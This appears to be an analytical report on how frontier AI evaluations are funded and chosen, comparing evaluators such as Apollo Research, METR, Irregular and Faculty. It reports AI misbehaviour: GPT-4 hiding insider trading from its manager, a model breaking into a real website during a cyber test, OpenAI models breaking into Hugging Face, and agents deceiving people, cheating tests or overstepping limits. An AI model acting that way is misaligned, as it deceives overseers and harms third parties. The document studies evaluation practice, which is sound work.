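Standard formats are useful because they make results comparable. If an evaluator changes the harness and the tasks each time, nobody can tell whether a higher score reflects a better model or an easier test. OpenAI cites METR's time-horizon work as a good example, because METR retested models after changing its tasks and software. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) found that developers sometimes report even the same biology benchmark differently. OpenAI's report on o3 fully or partly met 11 of 20 applicable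 reporting criteria for one biology test and 8 of 22 for another. A common format would help readers of these reports, but it matters less for the first study of a new question, which has no earlier results to match.

Developers also have practical reasons for short deadlines. Charnock and colleagues note that longer evaluations take up employees' time and may delay a release. The model may also change so much in 20 business days that the evaluator's results no longer apply to the released version. Anthropic dealt with this last problem by running its own slower tests, trials with people and expert red teaming, on an earlier snapshot of Opus 4.6. It then used automated tests to check that the snapshot was about as capable as the later versions. Outside evaluators could also start early if developers gave them snapshots. This would work better for capabilities than for propensities, because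 training in the final weeks can change how a model behaves without much changing what it can do.

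## What published evaluations cover, and who carried them out

Developers decide which tests to describe in a system card, so the cards reflect what companies chose to publish as well as what they did. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* links each of 519 evaluations to the organisation that ran it and to that organisation's funders. On average, there are about seven evaluations per card, and outside organisations ran roughly two of them. The same outside evaluators recur across developers, and some are partly funded by the developers they help to evaluate. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, the main specialised organisations are all in the United States and the United Kingdom.

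These figures count evaluations regardless of size. METR's three-week evaluation of GPT-5 and a question set that takes an afternoon to run could each count as one, so outsiders' share of the work may be well above or below a third.

Funding for the evaluations is significantly more concentrated than chance would produce. This is unsurprising, because few funders take an interest in AI safety and they don't pick recipients at random. But the concentration makes it harder to compare grant-funded evaluators with paid ones. If ten grant-funded groups all depend on the same two foundations, their choices of topic reflect those foundations' priorities more than what evaluators generally study without developers' money.

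### Social effects in developers' reports

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, studied subjects that safety frameworks mostly leave out. Sixteen volunteers scored how well the reports accompanying 186 model releases covered seven social effects. The releases came from frontier developers, smaller companies, universities and government laboratories. For each effect, a report got 0 for no mention, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for concrete results and 3 for results with enough detail to interpret them properly. On 390 items that two people scored independently, the two scores were identical 85% of the time. The published version of the paper compares these reports with 248 third-party sources.

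| Social effect | Release reports that mention it | Third-party results found |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 50% | 1,388 |
| Financial cost | 46% | 164 |
| Environmental cost | 41% | 154 |
| Unequal performance across groups | 35% | 386 |
| Bias and stereotypes | 33% | 465 |
| Privacy | 17% | 162 |
| Labour of data workers and moderators | 8% | 0 |

Developers' reports scored 0.77 on average and third-party evaluations 2.64, but that comparison exaggerates the difference. Reuel and colleagues found the third-party sources by searching for work on each subject, so an outsider who ignored a subject was left out, while a developer who ignored it got a zero. About two thirds of the scores for release reports are zeros. Without them, the developers' average is about 1.7, which halves the gap. Developers do give less detail than outsiders on these subjects, but much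 of the difference comes from subjects they don't mention.

Reporting has also declined in some areas. Meta gave detailed results on bias for its OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2 models but mentioned it only vaguely for its most recent release in the sample. Environmental reporting fell sharply after the third quarter of 2023. The quarterly averages are noisy because the mix of developers keeps changing. The average bias score, for instance, jumped from 0.32 to 1.09 between the second and third quarters of 2025. Comparisons within one company, like Meta's, are therefore better evidence of a decline.

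### The reasons developers give

Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people in September and October 2025 about why these gaps exist. Five worked for companies, two for nonprofits, two at universities and one for a civil society organisation.

An employee who works on model design at an American company said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". The employee said that bias gets reasonable consideration at the company but isn't a priority, and that the company plays it down because of the political climate. An employee who develops evaluations at a Canadian company called the environment "a touchy subject" and said that companies don't report on it because they don't want to look bad.

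These answers describe two different decisions, though both leave the same blank in a system card. A company that measures its energy use and hides the result still has people who know how to measure energy use. If it never runs the test, it has no reason to hire or train anyone for it, and the field misses out on that expertise.

Sensitive content gets more attention partly because it threatens companies' reputations. A university researcher said that companies already include toxicity in their risk management but see less reputational risk in bias and unequal performance. A start-up employee said that sensitive content also gets more attention because it is easier to define and measure, at least once the evaluator has chosen a cultural background. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model would also predict a preference for what can be measured.

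Some interviewees described practical obstacles. An evaluator at a French company said that most social effects lack meaningful tests and that designing new ones takes a very long time. Someone at a nonprofit blamed a lack of research staff. Even environmental impact is hard to work out when a cloud provider won't reveal where its data centre is.

Reuel and colleagues conclude that privacy and labour go unreported largely because reliable methods are missing, while environmental reporting fell because incentives changed. The environmental case is more useful for studying developers' influence because developers had already reported environmental impacts, so difficulty alone can't explain why they stopped. For a subject that developers never measured, difficulty alone might explain the lack of reporting.

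The interviews are direct testimony about motives, which is rare in this field, but they have several weaknesses. The researchers recruited people through their own contacts and those people's contacts. They showed interviewees charts of the trends before asking for explanations, which may have encouraged answers that fitted the charts. The interviewees are anonymous, so readers can't tell whether any of them works for a frontier developer. They also talked mainly about what companies test and publish themselves. An optional part of the interview guide asked how far companies rely on outside evaluators and whether they run tests they don't publish. Full answers to those questions would be more informative about outside testing than the published quotations are.

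### Public benchmarks and the EU's list of risks

Coverage is very different in public benchmarks, the question sets that anyone can run on a model. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) compared six of them with the capabilities and propensities listed in the European Union's code of practice. They reviewed documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google to see which benchmarks these companies use, chose five of those, and added Humanity's Last Exam, a newer set of expert questions. Together the six contain 194,955 questions.

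Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash then labeled each question by which of the code's 22 categories it tested. On a sample of 597 questions, its labels agreed well with human experts'. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities.

The model assigned 104,640 questions to hallucination, the tendency to present false information as fact, and 56,249 to discriminatory bias. It assigned 31 to cyberattack, 17 to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and 5 to autonomy. No question tested whether a model could evade human oversight, replicate itself or carry out AI research.

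The size of the imbalance depends heavily on how the study sorted the questions. The study counted a wrong answer to a factual question as a hallucination, so almost any exam could serve as a hallucination test. As a result, about 88,600 of the hallucination questions come from MMLU, a benchmark built from academic and professional exams. Most of the 813 misalignment questions test knowledge of ethical theories, and more than 96% of the bias questions come from a single benchmark, BBQ.

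The result for manipulation is the most misleading. Prandi and colleagues report that 88% of the questions concern harmful manipulation, but they count hallucination and bias as components of it. Only 642 questions, or 0.3%, concern a model's ability to manipulate, persuade or deceive. Persuasion therefore gets little direct coverage in these benchmarks, as in the outside tests that developers describe.

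The number of questions on weapons also depends on which benchmarks are counted. SecureBio's tests were on the list of benchmarks that OpenAI and Anthropic use, but Prandi and colleagues did not include them in the final six. Adding SecureBio's 322-question Virology Capabilities Test would raise the number of weapons questions from 17 to 339. They would still make up only 0.2% of the total, because MMLU alone has 115,700 questions.

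Prandi and colleagues acknowledge that they left out specialised, often confidential work by evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research. They argue that this supports their point, since such work is not part of a standard public record. That is a fair complaint about accountability, but developers publish many of these results in system cards. The study shows that six popular benchmarks barely cover loss of control, but it does not establish that the risk goes untested.

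### Research by companies and universities

If developers' commercial interests determine what gets studied, university researchers are likely to study different topics from company researchers. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) roughly compares the two groups. It covers 9,439 papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025 by five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. The researchers used keywords and an OpenAI model to pick out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability and sort them into eight categories. They divided credit for each paper among institutions in proportion to the number of authors from each.

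The companies' safety papers increasingly focused on alignment and on testing and evaluation, mostly before deployment. Work on ethics and bias was far more prominent at the universities. Strauss and colleagues also searched for eight subjects that matter once people are using a model, including medicine, finance, misinformation and copyright. These subjects appeared in 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities'.

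The overall gap is small, and the individual subjects are more informative. Dividing the number of papers on each subject by each group's total gives these shares:

| Subject | Companies | Universities |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, including hallucinations and coding errors | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| Medical settings | 0.6% | 1.5% |
| Misinformation | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| Behaviour, including persuasion, sycophancy and addictiveness | 0.4% | 0.4% |

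Companies gave twice as much of their attention to accuracy as universities did, and about a third as much to misinformation. Customers notice and care about accuracy, so this fits a commercial explanation. But universities, which don't sell models, neglected persuasion and related behaviour just as much as companies did. One possible reason is that neither group thought the subject important. Another is that, as Strauss and colleagues point out, outsiders can't see how people use a company's products, and research on how a model influences its users is hard to do without that information.

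The shares are rough. They depend on chosen terms appearing in titles and abstracts, so a paper about emotional dependence on a chatbot could be missed if it used other words. Some subjects also have very few papers. Behaviour, for example, has 6 from companies and 16 from universities. The count excludes system cards, and companies may study subjects without publishing anything. Google DeepMind's output fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, and Strauss and colleagues cite reporting that the company may be holding research back for competitive reasons.

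Strauss and colleagues attribute the companies' priorities to commercial incentives and a philosophy concerned with existential risk. Their data can't separate the two, so developers and evaluators may study the same topics because they share beliefs.

### Why the counts disagree

The studies appear to contradict each other. Prandi and colleagues find a great many questions on bias, while Reuel and colleagues find that developers increasingly neglect the subject. The outside tests of GPT-5 mostly covered biology, cyberattack, autonomy and deception.

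| Study | What it counts | Most common subject or type | Important omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* | Evaluations cited in system cards | Internal evaluations | Undisclosed tests and funding |
| Reuel and colleagues | Social effects mentioned in reports | Sensitive content | Severe misuse and autonomy |
| Prandi and colleagues | Questions in public benchmarks | Hallucination | Specialists' own tests |
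| Strauss and colleagues | Research papers | Alignment and testing (companies) | System cards and unpublished work |

Much of the disagreement comes from counting different things. A benchmark on bias can generate tens of thousands of questions from templates, whereas a single autonomy task may take an expert days to build. Counting questions therefore makes bias look like the field's main concern, though it could easily look secondary if hours of work were counted instead.

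The benchmarks' age also affects what they cover. Five of the six in *Bench-2-CoP* date from 2022 or earlier, before developers began publishing safety frameworks. Prandi and colleagues suggest that the benchmarks reflect the failures people could observe at the time, such as bias and misinformation. Models then were also too weak to help much with a cyberattack, so there was less reason to test for that ability.

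Secrecy also lowers the public counts. People who write questions about making biological weapons have good reason not to post them online, because the questions could help an attacker and models might learn the answers in training. Public benchmarks will therefore contain few such questions even if evaluators write many.

The studies also differed in what they included. Reuel and colleagues looked for reports by METR, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute but left them out of their figures because most of this work concerns other subjects, such as biosecurity. The study's results therefore don't describe what evaluation vendors do.

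The findings are compatible once these differences are taken into account. Public benchmarks and academic studies focus more on bias and factual error, while the tests that developers arrange with outsiders focus more on severe misuse and autonomy. The theory of developer demand predicts this split, since the topics vary with who chooses them. But the two groups also differ in age, format, secrecy and access to models, and any of these could produce a similar split.

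### Unpublished work and the missing comparison

Published evaluations rarely show whether the developer requested the subject, the evaluator proposed it or a foundation paid for it, so developers' influence on what gets tested is hard to trace. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 on how well they explained their context. On a scale from 0 to 2, the reports averaged 1.25 for describing what was evaluated but only 0.15 for explaining how the evaluators were selected and paid. Only three scored above zero on selection and payment, and none of the three was from METR, Apollo Research or the UK AI Security Institute.

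Unpublished tests are a bigger problem. Suppose that a fraction u of all outside tests never becomes public, and that a subject accounts for a share s of the published ones. Its true share must then lie between

(1 − u)s and (1 − u)s + u

The lower limit applies if none of the unpublished tests concern the subject, and the upper limit if all of them do. If a third of tests are unpublished and persuasion makes up 2% of the published ones (both figures are invented), its true share could be from 1.3% to 35%. The upper limit is implausible, but the published record doesn't rule it out. The interviewee's remark about the environment suggests that developers might well commission tests on embarrassing subjects and keep the results private.

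Counts can still settle some narrower claims. They can refute a claim that nobody works on a subject, or show that a company has stopped reporting something it used to report. When somebody else has supplied a list of needs, as the EU's code does, counts can also identify candidates for undone science in a defined set of tests. But the code appeared after all six benchmarks, so its list can't show that their creators ignored a known request.

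The data collected by Strauss and colleagues end in March 2025, a month before OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework, which makes them a natural baseline for measuring what happened next. But they include only six company papers on behaviour in just over five years, little more than one a year. If papers appeared at random at that rate, about a third of years would have none even if priorities hadn't changed. A researcher would need several years of data, or a broader measure such as staff time, to detect a decline.

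No count of published evaluations can show what evaluators would have studied if somebody else had paid them. University papers are an imperfect guide to this because academics differ from evaluation firms in their skills, deadlines and access to models. It would be better to compare the same evaluators' work before and after developers became their customers.

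## How evaluators' expertise followed, or led, their customers

The histories of Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular, METR and Faculty allow a rough version of that comparison. A case is supply-led if the evaluator was already studying a subject when developers began to want it studied, and demand-led if the evaluator built its expertise in response to developers' interest. An early start can reflect a commercial forecast as well as conviction, so it also matters what the founders said at the time and whether they stood to make money.

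### Apollo Research and scheming

Apollo Research launched in May 2023, and its founders said they would focus on detecting deception by AI models. That November it published a demonstration in which GPT-4 played a stock trader in a simulation. The model traded on an insider tip and then hid the reason from its manager. OpenAI's first safety framework, published a month later, did not include scheming among the dangers it tracked.

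OpenAI reported Apollo's tests in the o1-preview system card in September 2024, 16 months after Apollo launched. OpenAI called for outside scheming evaluations and made related additions to its framework later, so Apollo had chosen its subject before OpenAI took any of these steps.

The sequence doesn't prove that Apollo created the demand. Researchers had worried about deceptive AI for years before Apollo existed. The o1 models also reasoned at length before answering, which made scheming more plausible and easier to spot in the written reasoning. OpenAI might therefore have wanted tests for scheming even without Apollo, but it would have had to find or train somebody else to run them.

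Apollo's expertise led customer demand, and customers have since influenced how it works more than what it works on. In September 2025, Apollo published a study with OpenAI on training models to scheme less, which it could not have done without a developer to carry out the training. Its four months inside OpenAI should let it study training and internal use, neither of which it could examine in its 12 days with Claude Opus 4.6. Watcher, Apollo's monitoring product, is the clearest commercial pull on its research, because engineers who maintain it have less time to study scheming. It is unclear how much time Watcher takes, but the product is at least close to Apollo's original subject.

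### SecureBio and virology

SecureBio grew out of concern about engineered pandemics. Its founder, the MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt, had worked on biological risk for years before chatbots could discuss virology. In June 2023 he and his colleagues described a classroom exercise in which students without scientific training asked chatbots about potential pandemic pathogens. The researchers concluded that chatbots could make dangerous knowledge easier to obtain.

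Developers had reached a similar view independently. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it had asked outside experts to test whether the model could help with dangerous biology. Neither SecureBio nor the developers had to persuade the other that the subject mattered, so shared beliefs explain this case well.

The link to developers' money is clearer in SecureBio's work. The AI Safety Fund supported SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, which came out in April 2025 as a reusable set of questions, the format Anthropic had asked for in 2024. OpenAI has since used the test, and Anthropic named SecureBio as one of its evaluators in October 2026, so the test probably has enough users to justify its cost.

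This does not show that developers chose the format, because academics also like question sets, which are cheap to run and easy to compare. Evidence that SecureBio dropped a plan for something slower, such as a laboratory trial, because it had no customer would show that demand determined the format. Without such evidence, SecureBio seems to have chosen the subject itself, and it is unclear whether developers influenced the format.

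### Irregular and cyberattack

Irregular started as Pattern Labs in 2023, the year the first safety frameworks appeared. By 2025 it was testing the cyberattack capabilities of OpenAI's o3. It took its present name in September 2025, when it also announced $80 million from investors. Investors expect a company to grow, so Irregular has a stronger reason than a nonprofit to sell each piece of work to as many developers as possible.

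An accident in July 2026 suggests that Irregular does reuse its work. The company was running exercises in which a model has to find hidden information by breaking into a simulated system. According to OpenAI, the name of one fictional target matched a real internet address by chance, and Irregular had mistakenly left the test connected to the internet. The model broke into the real website, apparently treating it as part of the exercise. Irregular paused the evaluations and told the affected parties. When OpenAI published its account, Irregular's investigation had found no effect beyond the site's own data.

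Irregular also reported related incidents involving other developers' models in the same testing environment. Several customers were therefore sharing one environment, as would be expected when tests can be reused. The accident also shows that one faulty configuration can affect the tests of every developer that uses it.

In response to the accident, Irregular is writing a white paper on how to contain models during cyberattack tests, and OpenAI plans to take part. OpenAI also said it would review how it agrees on the scope of risky tests, assesses requests for internet access and decides when testers must stop. Before the accident, a cyber evaluator mainly had to know how to build a realistic target, but now it also has to show that it can keep a capable model inside the test. Irregular can probably sell that skill to the same customers.

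The white paper clearly follows demand, though Irregular would have needed to repair its reputation in any case. It is less clear why Irregular's founders originally specialised in cyberattack. They might have chosen it because frontier developers wanted it or because they already knew the subject. The timing fits both explanations, so the case is undecided, though it leans towards demand since 2025.

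### METR, which takes access but no fees

METR is the best case for separating the effects of access from those of money, because it accepts tokens and access from developers but not fees. It also refuses donations made by frontier developers' employees or at their direction.

In early 2023, OpenAI and Anthropic let METR's staff test versions of GPT-4 and Claude before release. The staff were then a team called ARC Evals inside the Alignment Research Center, another nonprofit, and announced their independence that September. According to METR's list of updates, they offered bounties in December 2023 for tasks that would measure autonomous agents. In May 2024 they advertised for machine-learning engineers to build tests of AI research, two months before Anthropic requested such tests in its call.

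The advertisement suggests that METR led developers, but METR was in regular contact with them and might have known what they would want. Its disagreement with them about the format of testing is more convincing evidence. In January 2025 METR argued that testing models before public deployment was an inadequate way to manage AI risk, because a model can be dangerous while its developer is still using it internally. At the time, developers were offering outsiders the chance to test models shortly before release. METR kept accepting these offers but also began to build an alternative.

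In October 2025 METR reviewed a report in which Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models was very low but not negligible. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) explains that Anthropic provided drafts of the report with and without redactions. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) then announced a new line of work on the risks posed by whole companies. METR's pre-release assessment of GPT-5 had inspired the idea, so the access a developer granted for assessing one model helped METR see the need to study whole companies.

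METR proposed the pilot, an assessment of four companies, and the developers agreed to it a few months later. Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, they gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR later said that assessing a company periodically was a much more promising way to evaluate misalignment than assessing one model at release.

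The pilot also included work that would be hard to sell again. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) mentions eight open-ended challenges, ranging from hacking METR's own infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight. If buyers influence what evaluators study, donor-funded evaluators should do more of this one-off work than paid ones. METR fits that prediction, although nobody has counted such projects at a comparable paid firm.

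In October 2026 METR gained its closest access yet when six of its employees moved into Anthropic's offices, with company equipment and access to internal tools. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions, but it can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

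METR used this access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI speeds up AI research. METR had been preparing to study this question for years. It advertised for engineers in 2024, and by November 2025 it had hired a senior economist from OpenAI and was running a trial with about 40 programmers to measure how much AI tools help them. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

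These redactions could affect what the rest of the field studies. An economist outside Anthropic can read METR's conclusion but cannot re-analyse the evidence or try a different method on it. If the best evidence on a subject stays inside companies, only evaluators with employee-like access can make much progress on it, and the developer decides who gets that access. Commenting on METR's move, Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that repeatable tests and evaluators' expertise matter as well as access.

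METR chooses what to study based on its own interests and expertise rather than on demand from AI developers. Even so, access alone has influenced its work in smaller ways, by determining which companies it can assess, when, and with what evidence.

### Faculty and the Accenture agreement

Faculty came to evaluation from selling AI to businesses. Its main product, Frontier, connects a company's data and AI models to help it make decisions. eWeek's *Accenture Expands AI Capabilities With Faculty Acquisition* reports that Novartis and other life sciences firms used it to improve how they run clinical trials. Faculty also had some experience of AI safety. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Accenture To Buy UK AI Group Faculty In Billion Dollar Deal*, it had worked with OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, and paid particular attention to bias, privacy and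 whether people can understand a model's output.

Accenture was already one of Anthropic's commercial partners. In December 2025 the two companies agreed to fund a joint centre inside Accenture to design new products based on Claude, according to Anthropic. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026).

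The evaluation agreement followed on 18 September 2026. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) puts Faculty in charge of a programme that includes evaluating and red teaming models, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this work. Accenture's shares rose 7% in extended trading (Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic, Accenture To Invest $2 Billion in AI Model Evaluation*, 2026), so investors evidently saw a business opportunity.

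The combined investment comes to at least $400 million a year. In late 2025 METR estimated that it could make excellent use of about $15 million in 2026, or $5 million for each of its three main lines of work. The Accenture programme could spend more than 25 times as much each year. The comparison is rough, because the money may cover computing and office space as well as research, and Accenture may use its half to serve other customers. If each employee cost $500,000 a year including computing, which is an invented figure, the programme could pay for 800 people. METR's website lists about 25 technical staff outside its leadership.

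Spending on that scale could change the field's expertise even if nobody at METR, Apollo or SecureBio changes what they study. In the selection model, newcomers copy the methods of the largest groups. If Faculty trains most of the next generation of evaluators, they will know its standard tests best.

The content of those tests is still uncertain. Anthropic says that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, so Faculty may have a lot of freedom to shape the work. Anthropic also expects Accenture to draw on its knowledge of how businesses use AI. That could lead evaluators to study neglected questions about how models behave in real workplaces, or it could lead them to focus on the failures that matter to Accenture's corporate clients and overlook those that affect, for example, lonely people who talk to a chatbot every night.

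Anthropic is paying for the work directly because the pooled or government funding it would prefer does not yet exist. It also says that evaluators should not depend financially on the company they assess. Accenture as a whole is too large to depend on Anthropic, but a new team that gets most of its budget from this agreement might.

Faculty is the clearest case of an evaluator's expertise following customer demand. It had done some safety work before, but it built most of its capacity after the customer committed, and that commitment determined the broad areas in which it built.

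### Selling training environments

Evaluators could also earn money by helping developers train models. A training environment is a simulated setting in which a model practises tasks and a program scores the results, so that training can reinforce whatever scored well. An agent evaluation has the same parts (a task, a harness and usually an automatic scorer), so engineers who can build one can generally build the other.

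The market for environments is much larger than the market for tests. In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year, whereas the AI Safety Fund has received a little over $10 million in total. Developers also constantly need new environments, because a model learns little from tasks it has already mastered.

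Nothing discussed so far shows that any of the five evaluators has entered this market, although a confidential sale might leave no public record. METR refuses company money, so it cannot enter. It gives away Hawk, its software for running large numbers of evaluations, which at least one government body uses. Apollo sells Watcher, but customers use it to monitor agents, not to train them. Irregular seems the most likely of the five to be tempted, since it already builds simulated networks for several developers.

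The effect on research would depend mostly on whether the evaluator could hire new people to build the environments. Suppose an evaluator has ten engineers, all doing research, and each engineer who builds environments earns enough profit to pay for half a new researcher. If six of the ten move to building environments, their profit pays for three new researchers, and the research staff falls from ten to seven. If the evaluator can instead recruit six new people to build the environments, the research staff grows from ten to thirteen. The first case is probably closer to reality, because skilled engineers are scarce and developers pay them very well.

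Selling training environments could also make the evaluator's own tests less reliable. If a developer trains a model on tasks that resemble an evaluation, a high score may show only that the model was trained on similar tasks. The evaluator would have to keep the two products well separated, either by building separate tasks for each or by selling environments only in subjects it doesn't test.

Building environments would be a poor way to fund research on neglected questions, because environments only suit tasks that a program can score quickly, such as a cyberattack exercise with a clear result. An evaluator that wanted to study how a model influences a user's beliefs over six months would learn little from building them, because that influence has no clear result to score.

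### Five histories compared

| Evaluator | What it worked on first | What developers did | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Deception, from 2023 | Used its tests from 2024; gave it embedded access in 2026 | Supply-led |
| SecureBio | Engineered pandemics, before chatbots | Helped to fund its virology test; used it in 2025 | Supply-led in subject, undecided in format |
| Irregular | Cyberattack, from about 2023 | Bought tests by 2025; backed work on containment in 2026 | Undecided, leaning towards demand |
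| METR | Autonomous capabilities, from about 2023 | Gave access from the start and employee-like access in 2026 | Supply-led in subject, steered by access |
| Faculty | Business software, with some safety work | Committed large sums in 2026 | Demand-led |

The three supply-led cases are weaker evidence against developers' influence than they may seem. In Holman and Bruner's model, the researchers all choose their methods before the sponsor arrives, so every history would look supply-led, but the sponsor still changes the field by deciding who grows. The five evaluators are also well known largely because developers work with them. A group that specialised in emotional dependence on AI in 2023 and never found a customer would not appear in the table. METR is a partial exception because it grew on donations, with commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026.

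### Before and after the incidents of summer 2026

The incidents of summer 2026 come closer to an experiment on whether evaluators follow demand. By late July, developers and the public had learned that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, and accounts of the accidents at Irregular and the UK AI Security Institute soon followed. Developers suddenly had a strong reason to find out why their models had misbehaved. If evaluators do follow demand, their work should have shifted afterwards towards studying propensities and investigating incidents.

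METR responded quickly, setting out on 28 July what an independent investigation should establish and what access it would need. The Decoder reported that METR wanted to know whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour, whether it had appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's planned remedy would address the cause. Investigators would need to run the models involved, interview staff, and either read complete transcripts or be able to reconstruct what happened. A full investigation could take weeks or months, though a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner.

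METR's list of updates has eight entries from late October 2025 to the end of June 2026, and nine from 28 July to 5 November 2026.

| Subject of the update | Before (8 months) | After (just over 3 months) |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation of a new model | 1 | 1 |
| Review of a developer's evidence or methods | 4 | 2 |
| Attack on a developer's internal monitoring | 1 | 1 |
| Agent incidents and misbehaviour | 0 | 3 |
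| Developers' safety policies | 1 | 0 |
| METR's own funding, security and confidentiality | 1 | 2 |

The main change is three new entries on incidents and misbehaviour, one of which is testimony to the US Senate. But the list has only 17 entries, and if they had fallen into the two periods at random, all three of these would have landed in the later one about 12% of the time. The list also omits some important work, including the Frontier Risk Report in May and METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, which METR now features first on its front page.

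METR had also chosen this direction before the incidents. In November 2025 it planned to start tracking unintended behaviour systematically during 2026. For the Frontier Risk Report, it collected incidents from system cards, companies' private reports and cheating in its own tests. It rated each incident by how far the agent had exceeded its instructions and how deceptive it had been. METR gave little weight to propensity benchmarks or staged demonstrations of misalignment. From the real incidents and other evidence, it concluded that agents faced with hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped limits to finish, or appear to finish, the work. It knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios.

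The incidents therefore seem to have changed developers' willingness to cooperate more than they changed METR's priorities. In the four months after the break-in at Hugging Face, Anthropic brought in Accenture and METR, while OpenAI let outsiders attack its internal monitoring and announced its embedded assessments. Anthropic is also in early discussions with Hugging Face about working with it as an evaluator.

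Some of this would probably have happened anyway. Anthropic had already let a METR employee test its monitoring in March, and the Accenture agreement came as pressure grew from regulators, other companies and researchers. But four months is very little time for several developers to open up this much, so the incidents probably made the change happen sooner.

Developers have been slower to open their training to outsiders. METR describes its published investigation of the break-in as brief, and the title mentions the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. The harder question in METR's July proposal was whether particular training runs had caused the misbehaviour. Answering it would require training records that only OpenAI holds, and probably much more time. Developers increasingly want evaluators to find out what happened, which helps them prevent a repeat and reassure the public.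 They have shown less sign of wanting outsiders to establish whether their training was at fault.

### Producing facts and analysing evidence

An incident investigation calls for different skills from a virology test, because the investigator mostly has to interpret records that the developer already has. In notes on third-party risk assessment, Buck Shlegeris, who leads Redwood Research, distinguishes between producing facts and analysing evidence. A test of cyberattack capabilities produces a new fact. Analysing evidence means working out what all the known facts imply about risk, as METR does when it reviews an Anthropic risk report.

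Shlegeris finds it odd that people so often treat gathering facts about a developer's risk and judging that risk as one activity. The skills may be very different, and during the most dangerous period outsiders will probably need to produce only a small share of the relevant facts, with developers reporting the rest. On this view, there is little reason for the people who try to break into a company's computers to work for the organisation that judges the company's overall risk.

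METR's experience is some evidence on the other side. Shlegeris classes the Frontier Risk Report as both kinds of work, and the two appear to have helped each other. METR discovered some of the incidents by watching models cheat in its own tests. It also spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring system, and this gave it evidence that no written description could have provided about how far to trust the system. An organisation that only read developers' reports might not know which claims to question.

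Developers influence the choice of questions differently in the two kinds of work. An evaluator who produces facts can usually design the test, even if the developer has picked the threat domain, while an evaluator who reviews a risk report starts from the developer's argument. Anthropic chose to include sections on automated research and on misalignment in high-stakes settings in its reports, and METR reviewed those sections. A reviewer can point out what is missing, and sometimes gets the text changed. After its review in May 2026, METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public report along lines the two had already discussed. But a reviewer has much less to work on when the developer has written no argument about a danger.

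Shlegeris also separates assessments of current risk from assessments of whether a developer is on track to handle later risks. In the notes, every completed project that relied on a developer's private information or cooperation concerns current risk. The completed projects on preparedness are ratings based on public information, such as the Future of Life Institute's safety index. Developers' demand may explain part of this, since a release decision depends on what a model can do now. Shlegeris gives another reason, that judging preparedness requires contentious assumptions about the future. Evaluators would leave the same gap whether they avoided the subject for that reason or had no customer for it.

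## What governments, foundations and pooled funds commission instead

If developers' demand decides what evaluators study, evaluators working for other buyers should study different things. The European Commission and the British government now order evaluations, and foundations fund others. Because developers control access to unreleased models, comparing the two groups works best for questions that evaluators can study on publicly available models.

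### Six lots from the European Commission

In 2025 the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU's AI Act, sought outside help in judging the risks of general-purpose models. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* put the value of the tender at €9,080,000. The Commission divided it into six lots:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (€1.8 million)
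- cyber offence (€2 million)
- loss of control (€1.8 million)
- harmful manipulation (€1.2 million)
- sociotechnical risks, meaning broad social harms such as discrimination (€1.2 million)
- software for testing AI agents (€1.08 million)

The first three subjects are also on developers' lists. But 30% of the money for specific risks goes to manipulation and social harms, which only Anthropic had asked outsiders to test.

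The Commission also specified less in advance than developers usually do. Under the tender notice, the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), contractors for each risk first hold workshops with the AI Office to work out how harm might occur and where to set thresholds, and then build tests. A vendor hired to test for a danger in a developer's safety framework normally starts with the developer's threat model.

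The new tests will be private to the Commission, so the contractors can't spread the cost over several customers. Six organisations share the weapons lot for three years, at about €100,000 a year each. On that budget, they will probably rely heavily on methods they already have.

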